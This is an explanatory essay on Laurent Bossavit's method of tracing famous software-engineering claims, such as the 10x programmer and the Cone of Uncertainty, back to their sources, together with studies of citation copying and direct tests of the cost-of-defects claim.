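# Laurent Bossavit's method of tracing citations back to their sources

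## How a weak claim comes to look like established research

Laurent Bossavit, a French software developer and consultant, traces famous claims about software development back through their citations to check the evidence behind them. He has often found little more than someone's opinion or a chart that later authors misread. He calls a claim a leprechaun when people widely take it for a research finding but the sources they cite don't support it, though the claim may still be true.

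Bossavit programmed for about twenty years, then worked as an independent consultant before heading Institut Agile. This French organisation, funded by a group of businesses, promotes Agile methods (ways of building software in short cycles with frequent feedback) and research into them. Glitch's interview *The 10X Programmer, and other Myths* (2015) introduces him as an early advocate of Extreme Programming, an Agile method, who wrote the first French book on it. He posts as Morendil on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and its failures.

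Bossavit's inquiry began with a chapter in the essay collection *Making Software* on the claim that the best programmers are about ten times as productive as the worst (the 10x claim). He answered the chapter in *Fact and folklore in software engineering* (2011), an article published in French on 1 November 2010 and in English on 5 January 2011. Five days later, The Third Bit's *McConnell Responds to Bossavit* (2011) linked to both versions. His LessWrong post *Diseased disciplines*, on a chart behind the claim that software errors cost more to fix the later they are found, was up by 14 February 2012, when another post there linked to it. His fullest statement is a book, *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, which he sells on Leanpub, a site where authors publish books they are still writing. Duncan's review dated the book to 2012 and gave its length as 144 pages. It has since grown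 to 158, and Bossavit still describes it as a work in progress. A note he added at the top of the 2010 article says that he no longer stands by it and prefers the book's version of the critique. The book keeps a chapter on the article's theory of how facts form, so he seems not to have abandoned that part.

### Six references for a leprechaun

The name comes from an invented sentence. In the opening chapter, part of the free sample on Leanpub, Bossavit has the reader imagine an author who declares, on the strength of decades of research, that bugs come from "bug-producing leprechauns who live in Northern Ireland fairy rings". Six references follow in brackets, from Broom 1968 to Haviland 2001. A reader who cares about evidence, and doesn't already rule out leprechauns, would be impressed. Yet the list could be worthless without anybody having forged anything. Bossavit gives seven ways for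 that to happen:

- The papers aren't empirical research at all.
- They support a weaker claim than the one in the sentence.
- They offer no direct support and only point to other research that does.
- The recent ones contain nothing original and merely cite the older ones.
- They are books, or as long as books, and the reader has to hunt for the relevant passage.
- They are obscure, out of print or behind a paywall, so hardly anyone can check them.
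- The author picked them from one side of a live controversy.

Several of these usually turn up together, as when somebody uses the phrase "recent research" for a new opinion piece that cites a very old paper. The two about access do a lot to hide the others, though they may look like minor nuisances. In *Fact and folklore* Bossavit complains of tracking down articles and whole books only to find that they didn't contain the conclusions he was looking for. Checking the sources for his book took him a few months, while anyone can copy six references in a minute.

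He also sorts leprechauns by how openly people state them. A tacit leprechaun is assumed but never stated. A manager who advertises for a "rockstar" programmer probably believes in very large differences in productivity, and a developer who praises a testing technique because it "reveals defects early" is relying on a belief about what late defects cost. A folklore leprechaun is stated openly, in a blog post or on a slide, by someone who hasn't looked at the original references. Often that person uses it to make a conclusion they hold for other reasons look better supported. A formal leprechaun comes from an author who did go through the literature and compile the references and who, in Bossavit's view, should have known better. Bossavit thinks popular authors matter most, because working programmers read few academic papers and get their research from popularisers, much as the general public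 gets its science from journalists.

### How a finding loses its hedges

Bossavit draws on Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who studied scientists at work, to explain why a row of citations is so persuasive. Latour uses the term *modality* for the wording around a statement that shows how certain it is or on whose authority it rests. This wording can make "water boils at 100 degrees" seem more or less credible without changing the statement itself. Adding "if I remember right" makes it doubtful, "everyone knows that" gives it authority, and "scientists know that" gives it a more exclusive authority.

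Bossavit treats a whole research paper as one long modality, and a citation as a short one. In his example, the boiling point of water becomes a fact in roughly these steps:

1. The first researcher reports that, under the conditions of the experiment and subject to various threats to validity, the boiling point lies within a hundredth of a degree of 100, at 95% confidence.
2. A second researcher writes that preliminary work by Jones (2001) "suggests" a boiling point of 100 degrees, and confirms it with slightly different equipment.
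3. A third cites numerous studies, Jones among them, as having shown that the figure is about 100, and goes on to examine how it varies with air pressure.
4. Another simply calls the boiling point of pure water established, and studies what happens when one adds salt.
5. In the end nobody cites anyone. An experimenter who needs a temperature of 100 degrees brings some water to the boil.

By the last step, researchers state the claim without qualifiers and use it to produce other knowledge. Not every claim gets this far, because later work can overturn a much-cited early study and most results are forgotten.

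Bossavit argues that folklore follows neither path. The 10x claim goes back to a 1968 study, and more than forty years later people still introduced it with "numerous studies have shown". The figure they gave varied between 5, 10 and 20. Nobody had turned the claim into something usable, such as a hiring test that picks out the very productive programmers. Instead, Bossavit found essay after essay in which the author used the claim to support whatever advice came next.

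This warning sign is useful, but a claim's wording is a less reliable guide than whether the claim has a repeatable result behind it. Writers can have honest reasons to keep writing "studies show". Anyone with a kettle and a thermometer can check the boiling point of water, while a statistical finding about people may need its references for as long as anyone relies on it. Nor can the absence of "studies show" by itself separate fact from folklore, because Bossavit also describes tacit leprechauns. A manager who hires on an unstated belief in rockstars has dropped every qualifier, just as the experimenter boiling water has. The difference is that the experimenter gets 100 degrees every time, while the manager has no comparable result.

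An *information cascade* occurs when people accept something they ought to doubt because they see others apparently accepting it. Meanwhile, the written record changes through *citogenesis*, a word from the webcomic xkcd. Bossavit describes this process in stages in *The Making of Myths*. A recognised authority makes an informal claim. Later authors, who want some of that authority for themselves, refer to the claim as "research". The next generation counts each of those references as a separate piece of research, so the claim seems to have been replicated several times. Eventually researchers take the result so much for granted that they publish "studies" of the topic without collecting the relevant data, and their readers count these as confirmation too.

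A citation chain is a series of texts that each cite an earlier one for a claim, and citation drift is the change in the claim along the way. Bossavit compares the drift to the telephone game, in which players whisper a message from one to the next until it no longer resembles the original. After talks in which he exposed this drift, many people told him that they found the data totally unconvincing but believed the claims anyway.

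### The Cone of Uncertainty

The case he works through in most detail in the sample is the Cone of Uncertainty, a diagram that shows how far off an estimate for a software project is likely to be at each stage. Its two curves start at four times the true figure and a quarter of it, so a team might initially estimate a one-year project at four years or three months. The curves then converge and meet at the end of the project.

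Bossavit used to teach with the diagram. Once, while drawing it for a class of software engineers, he stopped because he realised that he had no idea what he was talking about. The more he thought about it, the odder it looked. It is symmetrical, though software projects run late far more often than early. It also narrows steadily, though many projects stay at "90% done" for a very long time. He had assumed that somebody had plotted real estimates against real outcomes and drawn the curves around the points. This was reasonable, since the diagram appears in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) by Barry Boehm, an engineer at the defence contractor TRW, and the book's main subject is a cost model that Boehm built on a large database of projects.

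When Bossavit finally bought the book, he found a footnote on page 311 where Boehm said the ranges were "determined subjectively" and meant as 80% confidence limits, which means he expected one estimate in five to fall outside the curves. So the primary source (the text that first reports the data or observation on which a claim rests) contains an experienced engineer's judgement, which he labelled as such.

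In a 1990 paper on estimating the size of object-oriented systems, Luiz Laranjeira presented Boehm's judgement about the uncertainty of cost estimates as a study whose result "was empirically validated". He added no new data and cited the same section of Boehm's book that Bossavit had just read. Laranjeira then treated the curves as exponential decay and calculated how much design work a team must do up front to reach a chosen level of certainty. Bossavit calls this "castles in the air" and mentions accusations in later papers that Laranjeira made gross mathematical errors.

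Steve McConnell, a widely read author on programming practice, made the diagram famous in *Rapid Development* (1996), where he wrote that "research by Luiz Laranjeira suggests" that an estimate becomes more accurate as the team refines its definition of the software. But Laranjeira had assumed this and reasoned from it. A reader of McConnell's book now saw two names, Boehm and Laranjeira, and had every reason to count two pieces of research. A bibliography on the website of McConnell's company, Construx, later credited Laranjeira with a theoretical foundation for "the empirical observation" of the Cone, although nobody in this chain had made such an observation.

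The wording continued to get stronger. In *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty*, McConnell (2010) writes "Research has found" where the 1996 book had "suggests", and gives no reference. The vertical axis now represents the error "that has been found in estimates created by skilled estimators". The 2010 version also omits Boehm's 80% and the word "subjectively".

The Cone is badly sourced, but that doesn't make it wrong. Showing that it is wrong would take data, and at first sight some data supports it. In a later note, *Rubric*, Bossavit followed up two "empirical validations" from Wikipedia. One had no citation. The other led to a NASA handbook that gives an uncertainty of 0.75 at the requirements stage, which puts the limits at 1.75 and about 0.6 times the estimate. Bossavit objects that these are nowhere near the Cone's limits of 4 and 0.25. The comparison is unfair, because those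 limits apply to the very beginning of a project. McConnell's diagram has factors of 2 and 1.5 for the milestones on either side of the requirements work, and NASA's 1.75 falls between them. Bossavit's other objection is much better. Work of this kind assumes that uncertainty begins high and steadily falls, so it could never have shown otherwise.

The contrary data came from Todd Little, a friend of Bossavit's who had served with him on the board of the Agile Alliance. Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, examined projects at Landmark Graphics, the software company where he worked, using the estimates in project managers' status reports. The range of uncertainty was nearly identical from beginning to end. The errors followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. Boehm's limits, four times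 and a quarter, are also symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so Little's data conflict with Boehm's cone over whether the range narrows rather than over the shape of the errors.

Even a chart that did narrow might mean little. The Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) goes back to the Landmark data, 882 estimates from 121 projects, and points out a piece of arithmetic. No sensible manager estimates a total below the work already done. If a fraction *f* of the project is complete, the work done is *f* times the actual total, so

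estimate ≥ *f* × actual, and therefore actual ÷ estimate ≤ 1 ÷ *f*.

Halfway through, the project can take at most twice as long as currently estimated, and at 80% at most 1.25 times as long. The underestimate side of the cone therefore has to narrow, even if the managers have learned nothing. Measured this way, the range can't stay constant to the very end, so Little's constant range presumably refers to the time still remaining. The data are also limited because they come from one company and leave out cancelled projects, where one might expect some of the worst estimates.

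McConnell answers that the Cone is a best case. Skilled estimators on a well-run project can achieve it, and nobody can beat it except by luck. On a badly controlled project, the uncertainty forms a "Cloud" that lasts until the end. He made the same argument in an interview with Software Engineering Radio, describing the Cone as what is possible on a healthy project and saying that many teams leave their hardest problems until last. Bossavit supposes that McConnell adopted this position because of the controversy over Little's article. That is doubtful, since McConnell adapted the 2010 text from a book he published in 2006, the same year as the article.

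McConnell's position is hard to test, whenever he adopted it. If a project's estimates fail to narrow, the project can be called unhealthy, and if they come out better than the Cone, that can be put down to luck. Bossavit concludes that the model has lost all connection with data and serves mainly to win arguments with naive managers. In *Rubric*, he suggests slip charts as better evidence. They plot the date a team expects to finish against the date of the forecast, so a project that stayed a month from completion for two years would be easy to spot. To test McConnell's version with these charts, though, somebody would have to decide which projects were healthy before looking at their estimates.

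## Tracing a claim back to its source

Bossavit needed only one book to settle the origin of the Cone of Uncertainty, but few of his searches have been that short. Most lead through several texts, some hard to obtain, and may end without reaching any data.

A software tester mentions in the review *"The Leprechauns of Software Engineering" by Laurent Bossavit* (2015) that Bossavit's book includes a guide to using Google for this work. The free sample leaves the guide out, so the steps below are reconstructed from his published cases and a podcast interview, Ruby Rogues' *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering with Laurent Bossavit*.

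1. **Fix the exact claim.** People often quote the 10x claim as a comparison between the best programmers and average ones. Bossavit found that the original research compared the best with the worst, so it can't support the popular version.
2. **Find the reference.** He recommends library indexes, Google Books and Google Scholar.
3. **Obtain the text.** When he meets a paywall, or an article is nowhere online, he tries the author or someone at the author's university. At a workshop in Sweden, nobody could find the primary source for a claim about how projects divide their effort between requirements, coding and testing. Its authors worked at another Swedish university, so he set the search as homework, and somebody eventually emailed him a scan.
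4. **Compare the wording, numbers and charts with the claim.** Some advocates of Agile used to say that 70% of a $35.7 billion US defence budget had gone on failed software projects. Bossavit traced this to two slides in one presentation. One described seven projects, worth about $7 million in all, which government auditors had examined because they were already in trouble. The other gave the department's whole budget for computing. Someone had merged the two.
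5. **Repeat with whatever the source cites**, until the search reaches data or a dead end. Bossavit records the dead ends as well.
6. **Search forward** from the source to see who cited it, and when.

### Pressman and the IBM course notes

The cost-of-defects claim often comes with precise figures. In the first edition of his textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach* (1982), Roger Pressman put the cost of correcting an error at 1 unit if the team finds it during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 67 after release. In later editions the last figure became "between 60 and 100", for reasons Bossavit couldn't discover. Pressman wrote that the figures came from "actual cost data collected for large software projects" and cited *Implementing Software Inspections*, course notes from the IBM Systems Sciences Institute, dated 1981.

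The trail stops at the notes, which belonged to a commercial training course. Pressman's passage doesn't give the number of projects or the method used to measure the costs. In 2021 a reader told Bossavit that he had once owned IBM reports with similar measurements. Bossavit asked to see the evidence, but the reader didn't provide any in their exchange.

Writing as Morendil (2016), in *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty*, Bossavit followed the figures through later texts, most of which he picked at random from Google results. He graded each way of citing and stressed that he was judging the behaviour, not the person:

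- Pressman gets "at worst mildly" dishonest. Bossavit is lenient about 1982, when the discipline was young, but less so about the later editions that kept such a weak source.
- Van Megen and colleagues (1995) cite the IBM notes and add that Pressman summarised them. They get a complete pass.
- Johanna Rothman (2000) gives the edition and page of Pressman's book and says openly that her own examples are hypothetical. Bossavit objects only that she finds a "clear" trend in numbers she made up.
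- Joe Marasco (2007) credits Pressman and a Robert B. Grady without naming any work by either, and adds a chart that wasn't in the original. Bossavit calls this "shady".
- April Ritscher (2010) reuses Marasco's sentence without crediting him, which Bossavit considers mild plagiarism.
- Mukesh Soni and Shanai Ardi, in an article and a thesis from 2008, credit the IBM institute and leave Pressman out. Bossavit's word for this is "bullshit".
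- A 2014 conference paper on a development method called ZDLC has IBM researchers announcing a ratio of 200 to 1 in 2009. Bossavit treats this as fabrication and thinks a competent reviewer should have caught it.

Soni and Ardi made the claim look stronger by omitting the intermediate source. A reader who learns that a textbook author was summarising some course notes may well ask what was in the notes. "IBM has reported" sounds like the company's own published research, so anyone checking the claim would look for a report that may never have existed. Soni also garbled the claim, writing that an error found after release costs four or five times as much as one found during design, and up to 100 times as much as one found in maintenance. The first figure is far below Pressman's, and the second comparison makes no sense because maintenance happens after release.

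The 2014 paper cites a white paper from IBM Rational, a different part of the company. The white paper credits its data to a 1988 article by Boehm and Papaccio, who both worked at TRW. Bossavit adds that the IBM institute stopped using its name in the late 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with course notes dated 1981. One of those dates may be wrong, but the attribution is wrong either way, because the data came from TRW.

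Bossavit uses what he calls "commonality of error" to work out who copied from whom. An accurate reference looks the same whether the writer checked the source or copied it from somebody else. A shared mistake suggests copying, since two people are unlikely to make the same odd one independently. For example, Ritscher repeats both Marasco's wording and his unexplained pairing of Pressman with Grady. Bossavit suspects that she had read neither, though he admits he can't prove it.

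Numbers can also help identify a source. Ardi gives factors of 15 and 60, whereas the first edition of Pressman has 67 instead of 60, so her figures probably trace back to a later edition. Small slips that two texts share are much weaker evidence. Ardi and the 2014 paper both write "Science" where Pressman has "Sciences", but anyone might drop an *s*, and Bossavit does too.

### How often writers copy references

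Researchers have used shared mistakes to estimate how common copying is. Edward O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* misquoted the title of a pair of articles by the biologist W. D. Hamilton. In *An investigation of the validity of bibliographic citations*, Broadus (1983) examined 148 later papers that cited both the book and the articles, and found Wilson's error in 34 of them (23%). This figure misses anyone who copied a correct reference. Broadus doubted that the writers had intended "fraudulent use". In *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, a long list of academic myths, Gwern takes this to mean that they hadn't lifted whole bibliographies, not that they had all read Hamilton.

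Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, tried to estimate the invisible copying as well. They took a famous physics paper from 1973 with about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained misprints. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. The 151 writers who repeated an existing misprint had presumably copied it. If the other 45 all consulted the original, the share of readers among these writers is

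45 ÷ 196 ≈ 0.23.

Extending this to all 4,300 citations requires assuming that people copy correct references as readily as faulty ones. In the fuller model, each new writer finds the paper in someone's reference list, then either consults the original or copies the entry, with a small chance of adding a new misprint either way. The model estimates the share of citers who consulted the original at 0.22, or 0.17 after allowing for the limited number of citations. "Read Before You Cite!" concludes that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it.

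Simkin and Roychowdhury's first argument against coincidence was faulty. They put the chance of accidentally repeating someone's one-digit misprint in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000, but only 36 such misprints are possible. In *Theory of citing* (2011), they answered critics with a more realistic chance of 1 in 50. Coincidence would then account for only about 4 of the most common misprint's 78 appearances, so the argument for copying still holds.

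The 2011 study covers twelve famous papers. In its simulations, the estimated share of citing authors who had read the paper ranged from 10% to 49% for individual papers and was 18% for all twelve together. Some citing authors had repeated their own misprints, and allowing for this raises the simple estimate for the 1973 paper from 23% to 29%. The study's authors checked 88 misprints against the citing articles and found that 16 were errors in the citation database. They expect the share to be higher for less famous papers, at about four in ten for a paper with ten citations.

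The larger difficulty is that someone may read a paper and still copy its reference. A physicist could study it in a library and, months later, take the page number from another paper's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that copying a reference used to take as much effort as typing it from the original, and that anyone who looked up the paper with a faulty reference would probably have noticed the mistake. But the first reply holds only if the writer still has the paper at hand, and the second only if the writer found it through that reference. In 2011 they conceded that non-reading "cannot be rigorously proved". Their results are good evidence that people copied references, but much weaker evidence that those people hadn't read the papers.

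Mistakes in the content of a quotation are better evidence of whether writers read the source. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe Hoerman and Nowicke's study of a passage by the philosopher Ortega that two sociologists had misquoted in three places. Of seven later papers that cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions. Writers who had checked Ortega's book would be unlikely to repeat them, though seven papers is a tiny sample.

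For someone tracing a claim, it is more useful to know how often sources fail to support what writers cite them for. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked 32,074 citations in medical texts against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% of citations were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong, which usually means that the source didn't support the claim at all. The rate hasn't improved since the 1980s. Results varied so much that a new study might find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%, and the rate in writing about software could be higher or lower than in medicine.

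If serious errors occurred independently at a rate of 8%, a row of six references like the one behind Bossavit's leprechauns would contain at least one serious error about 39% of the time. But the errors aren't independent, because writers copy them. In a 2020 study on Gwern's list, Pavlovic and colleagues attributed a fifth of the inaccurate citations they found to chains of copying.

In many of the studies that Baethge and Jergas combined, citing a review for a finding that first appeared elsewhere also counts as an error. By that standard, crediting only Pressman for IBM's figures would be an error too. Van Megen and colleagues avoided both problems by naming the notes and the textbook.

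The cited source may also not exist. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, an audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references. The rate rose twelvefold from 2023 through 2025, but over the whole period it was about one in 24,000. Citing a real source that doesn't support the claim is still far more common.

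### Grady's chart

The Grady in Marasco's sentence was probably Robert B. Grady, whose *An Economic Release Decision Model* Bossavit had already tracked down for *Diseased disciplines*. Many texts on the cost of defects cite this work, which comes from the proceedings of a 1999 conference. The publisher had lost part of its archives in several moves, and several people who had cited the work no longer had a copy. A friend with academic contacts finally found one for Bossavit. It was a set of PowerPoint slides summarising Grady's earlier results, and its chart wasn't the one that other authors attributed to him.

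The attributed chart follows an error in the requirements and shows the cost of correcting it rising the later someone finds it. In Grady's own chart, every error comes to light after release, and what varies is the phase in which somebody made it. The earliest errors cost the most. A grid of the possible combinations shows how little the charts overlap:

| Phase in which the error arose | Found in requirements | Found in design | Found in code | Found in test | Found in operation |
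|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements or specifications | Attributed | Attributed | Attributed | Attributed | Both |
| Design | | | | | Grady |
| Code | | | | | Grady |
| Test | | | | | Grady |

Bossavit concludes that the two charts can't be about the same thing. He is right that nobody could have got the rising curve from Grady's slides, which have no bars for a requirements error found in design, code or test. But the charts conflict less than they seem to. According to the label on Grady's horizontal axis, each bar compares the cost of fixing an error after release with the cost of fixing it shortly after somebody made it, so any bar longer than 1 would mean that delay had made the error more expensive to fix. Taken at face value, the slides support the general claim but not the shape of the curve.

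The repair costs charted in Grady's 1999 slides are hard to take at face value. *Diseased disciplines* quotes his 1989 article in the Hewlett-Packard Journal, *Dissecting Software Failures*, as admitting that "This study didn't accurately record the engineering times to fix the defects". Grady used average times from several other studies instead. Bossavit presumes that the slides describe the same study, since they summarised old results and Grady had by then retired from the place where he obtained them. If so, the repair costs weren't Grady's own measurements, and anyone who treats him as confirming the earlier research may be counting some of that research twice.

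### Who cited Royce, and when

Reading a source shows what its author wrote, but not when other people began to rely on it. To find that out, Bossavit searches forward in time from the source. His best example is the paper usually credited with the waterfall model, in which a team completes a project in successive phases, from requirements to operation. In the usual story, Winston Royce invented the model in *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970), the paper was immediately popular, and the US military based its standards on it. Some advocates of Agile add that Royce described the process only to reject it, and that careless readers missed this.

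Bossavit used Google Scholar to list the texts that cite Royce in date order. Before 1987 there were very few, nearly all by authors at TRW. Citations jumped in 1987, when a major software engineering conference republished Royce's paper at Boehm's initiative. They jumped again around 2001, which Bossavit puts down to the growing popularity of Agile. He thinks Boehm had a good reason to revive the paper, because Boehm had just introduced his own "spiral" model of development and could contrast it with the older waterfall.

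So the paper was not an immediate success. It did not originate the idea either, because the same conference also republished a 1956 paper that had already divided development into stages. The paper may not have shaped military practice, either. In 1976 two of Boehm's colleagues wrote that a military standard had recognised the top-down approach, and they recommended Royce's paper as a jargon-free explanation of it. To Bossavit this looks like a contractor using the paper to justify existing practice.

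The paper does not support the Agile version either. Royce did write that the process "is risky and invites failure", but the sentence begins "I believe in this concept". Judging by its position, the warning seems to apply to a diagram with no feedback between phases. He called the version with feedback "fundamentally sound" and proposed five additions, including a prototype but also more documentation and formal customer approval.

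A forward search can miss influence that leaves no citation. In 1976 Boehm reproduced Royce's diagram without crediting him, and several early authors called it "Boehm's waterfall". A list of texts that cite Royce would omit anyone who took the diagram from Boehm, and any official who read Royce's paper but never published. Bossavit's search is therefore better evidence of when Royce became famous than of when his diagram began to influence how people worked.

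## Judging what the evidence shows once it is found

Some searches do end at a source with numbers in it. Bossavit then asks whether the numbers mean what people take them to mean.

### What counts as a defect, and what it costs

In *Fact and folklore in software engineering*, Bossavit borrows the idea of construct validity from the social sciences. A measurement has construct validity if the thing researchers want to measure exists and the measurement captures it. He complains that people in software seldom ask about either.

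In the comments under *Diseased disciplines*, a programmer offered a recent bug as a test case. A function sometimes took the arccosine of a number slightly above 1, which has no answer, so the screen showed "NaN" (not a number). Bossavit wanted a general procedure for telling that the repair was a bug fix rather than, say, an optimisation or a change the customer had requested. The programmer suggested the rule that software should never give an error message for valid input. Bossavit asked how many such rules it would take to sort a thousand bugs. The programmer guessed that about a dozen would cover 990 of them. Searching the project's history for the word "fix" would be quicker, but it would have missed this bug, because the repair was logged only as "adding boundary checks".

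A dozen rough rules may be good enough for bugs in code. Errors in requirements, which are the most expensive kind according to the cost-of-defects claim, are harder to identify because nobody can run a requirements document and watch it fail. Bossavit asks what one would compare the document with to find it wrong, and why one wouldn't call that other thing the requirements.

"Cost" is just as ambiguous. Bossavit separates the cost of fixing a bug from the damage the bug does. He mentions a well-known bug, introduced by disabling a single line of code, that went unnoticed for two years and was very cheap to fix but had large indirect costs. He also breaks the total into parts, such as noticing the fault, locating it, devising a change, adapting the rest of the program and issuing a new version. He thinks only the cost of adapting the rest of the program reliably rises as the program grows,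 and that it rises for any change, not only bug fixes. A manager deciding how much to spend on testing has good reason to consider the damage too, but figures for repair work don't measure it.

In the 2010 edition of his textbook, Pressman adopted an "industry average" of $977 to fix one defect, in place of the IBM course notes. Writing as Morendil in 2021, Bossavit reported that the numbers came through a company called Cigital and that some dated from before 1977. Cigital had made up a companion figure of $14,102. One of the underlying studies had lumped all changes to the software together, so nobody could have worked out how much was spent on defects. Nobody had adjusted for inflation either, which Bossavit estimated would have raised the $977 to about $3,265.

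His main objection would also apply to fresh data. To get an average cost per defect, someone divides the total cost by the number of defects, then averages the results across organisations that work in entirely different ways. Bossavit calls the result "absolutely meaningless". That goes a little far, since a company that counts consistently could still compare its own average from year to year. But another company could learn almost nothing about its next bug from that average.

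### NASA's $1.6 billion

In *Rocket science and big money* (2013), a LessWrong post, Bossavit takes apart a calculation by NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility, which checks the agency's software. Aleksis Tulonen, a reader of his book, had found the facility's 2006 report and spotted the absurdity. The report put the benefit of this checking at $1.6 billion for that fiscal year alone, close to a tenth of NASA's whole budget. The facility had spent $19 million on staff and multiplied that by a return on investment of 83 to 1:

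$19 million × 83 ≈ $1.6 billion.

The 83 came from a count of problems, or "issues". The facility gave each issue a weight for how much more it would supposedly have cost to fix once the software was in use. For issues found at the requirements stage, the weight was 200. There were 490 of these from the Space Shuttle and 304 from science missions:

(490 + 304) × 200 = 158,800.

Issues from later stages brought the weighted total to 186,505. Dividing this by the 2,239 issues gives about 83. So the "return on investment" is just the average weight, and about 85% of it comes from the one assumption about requirements.

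Bossavit compares this to a riddle that Gustave Flaubert used to tease his sister in 1841. The riddle gives a ship's tonnage, its cargo, the number of passengers and the direction of the wind, then asks how old the captain is. A reader can do arithmetic with the numbers, but they have nothing to do with the captain's age. In NASA's case, the $19 million paid for finding issues, while the weights concern the cost of fixing them. Other engineers fixed the issues, and the report doesn't give the cost of that work.

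He tries to rescue the calculation by granting NASA everything it needs. Suppose that every issue would otherwise have survived until the software was in use, and that repairs would then have cost 83 times as much. If the early repairs cost *F*, the saving is

83*F* − *F* = 82*F*.

This comes to $1.6 billion only if *F* is about $19 million. The engineers would then have spent almost exactly as much on repairs as the facility spent on finding the problems, and nothing in the report suggests that they did.

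The assumption about survival also matters a great deal. If engineers had caught the requirements issues one stage later, during design, the ratio for those issues would drop from 200 to 5. Applying the same assumption to the other stages, Bossavit gets an overall ratio below 3. He also mentions, but doesn't pursue, the fact that the Shuttle issues come from an unspecified period between 1993 and 2006, whereas the $19 million is a single year's spending. This mismatch undermines both NASA's sum and his own estimate that each issue cost about $9,000 to find. The checking may still have been worth the money, but one can't tell from these figures.

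### Looking for an observation that could go either way

Bossavit asked the commenters under *Diseased disciplines* for a cheap and easy experiment to test the cost-of-defects claim. He meant that they should first do the hard work of thinking through how the world would look if the claim were true and how it would look if it were false, then find "the smallest observation that discriminates" between the two.

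Most of the obvious observations don't show whether delay itself makes a bug harder to fix. One commenter proposed using the histories of open-source projects to plot the age of each bug against the number of lines changed to fix it. But another commenter had pointed out that bugs that stay hidden for a long time tend to be in complicated code, where any repair is harder. The plot could therefore slope upwards even if delay had no effect.

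To separate the two explanations, somebody has to vary the delay while keeping the bug the same. One commenter suggested planting defects at different stages of real projects, and estimated that this would take thousands of hours of engineers' time. Another thought two groups of four students would be enough. Others replied that differences in ability would hide any effect of the delay, and that such small projects don't produce the really expensive bugs. Bossavit suggested that the next time people fix a bug, they write down how they measured the cost, how they knew it was a bug and how they worked out when it arose.

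Ordinary project records can still be evidence against the claim. If late repairs cost no more than early ones even though complicated bugs push up their cost, a hundredfold increase is hard to believe.

### Unsupported or false?

In December 2018, members of a system safety mailing list argued about Bossavit's book. In *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, Morgan (2018) objected that "Not true and not proven are not synonymous" and gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was true long before Andrew Wiles proved it. Morgan added that anyone who calls a claim unproven must document the flaws in the studies behind it, and asked how many studies Bossavit had examined that rigorously.

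Bossavit had accepted the logical point eight years earlier. In *Fact and folklore* he wrote that he was "most emphatically not claiming" that programmers don't differ tenfold in productivity, only that nobody had demonstrated it. In the opening chapter of his book, he likewise says that such claims began as "somewhat reasonable hypotheses". He is sometimes less careful. In the NASA post he says that he has "debunked" the cost-of-defects claim, and under *Diseased disciplines* he likens it to the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. That idea is false, but a broken citation chain doesn't show that the cost-of-defects claim is false too.

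He also says that so much carelessness in citing a result makes him doubt the original data. That is a good reason to check the data, but it isn't evidence of what the data will show, because a later writer's sloppiness can't affect an earlier measurement. Morgan's demand for rigour therefore stands. Once Grady's chart is set aside, for instance, the older studies remain, and somebody has to examine them or collect better data.

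### Testing the cost-of-defects claim directly

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) searched the literature, and their results support Bossavit's account. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* or to related work, and they identified only nine sources based on real project data. One NASA paper included a table of supposed "studies", but Boehm's book was the only entry backed by actual data, and several of the others were fictitious examples.

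One of the nine sources is a 1998 report from Hughes Aircraft that covers more than 66,000 defects. Bossavit calls it the one somewhat credible study with detailed data that he has seen, and it doesn't fit the standard curve. Defects were expensive to fix during coding, and the average cost fell after that.

For their own test, Menzies and colleagues used records from 171 projects between 2006 and 2014, ranging from banking systems to medical devices. All the teams followed the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time by the minute and note the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers then asked whether issues from a given phase took longer to resolve when the team dealt with them later. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant at the 99% level and not trivially small. The median times, in minutes,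 were:

| Phase in which the issue arose | Earliest check | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

(A dash means that the researchers reported no figure; they left out combinations with too few cases.)

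Only the rise from 8 to 24 minutes for planning issues was statistically significant. One version of Boehm's curve has costs rising 40-fold before the software is delivered, and these data show no increase close to that. A smaller effect may well exist. Requirements issues took about two and a half times as long in integration testing as in the first review, but the times varied so much that the researchers couldn't distinguish this difference from chance.

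Menzies and colleagues calculated the time per defect by dividing the time a team spent on a review or test by the number of defects it dealt with in it. Bossavit attacks this kind of average. Here it probably does little harm to the main result, because a long test that turns up few defects makes late repairs seem to take longer, and the steep rise still did not appear. The average could still hide one very difficult bug among several easy ones.

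Other limits are more serious. The researchers ignored how severe the defects were. All the teams used a process designed to reduce risk, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. Above all, the data stop at delivery, and in many versions of the claim the steepest increase comes after delivery. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older studies reported large increases well before delivery. That is a fair reply to Boehm's curve, but it doesn't address bugs that users find. The researchers conclude only that the effect can't be assumed to hold everywhere.

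Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, did look beyond release. They compared 7,128 bugs that had escaped testing in open-source projects with the same number that developers had caught earlier. The median time to close an issue was 14 days for the bugs caught earlier. For the escaped bugs, it was 25 days in C or C++ projects and 28 in Java projects, which is roughly double and far less than a hundredfold increase.

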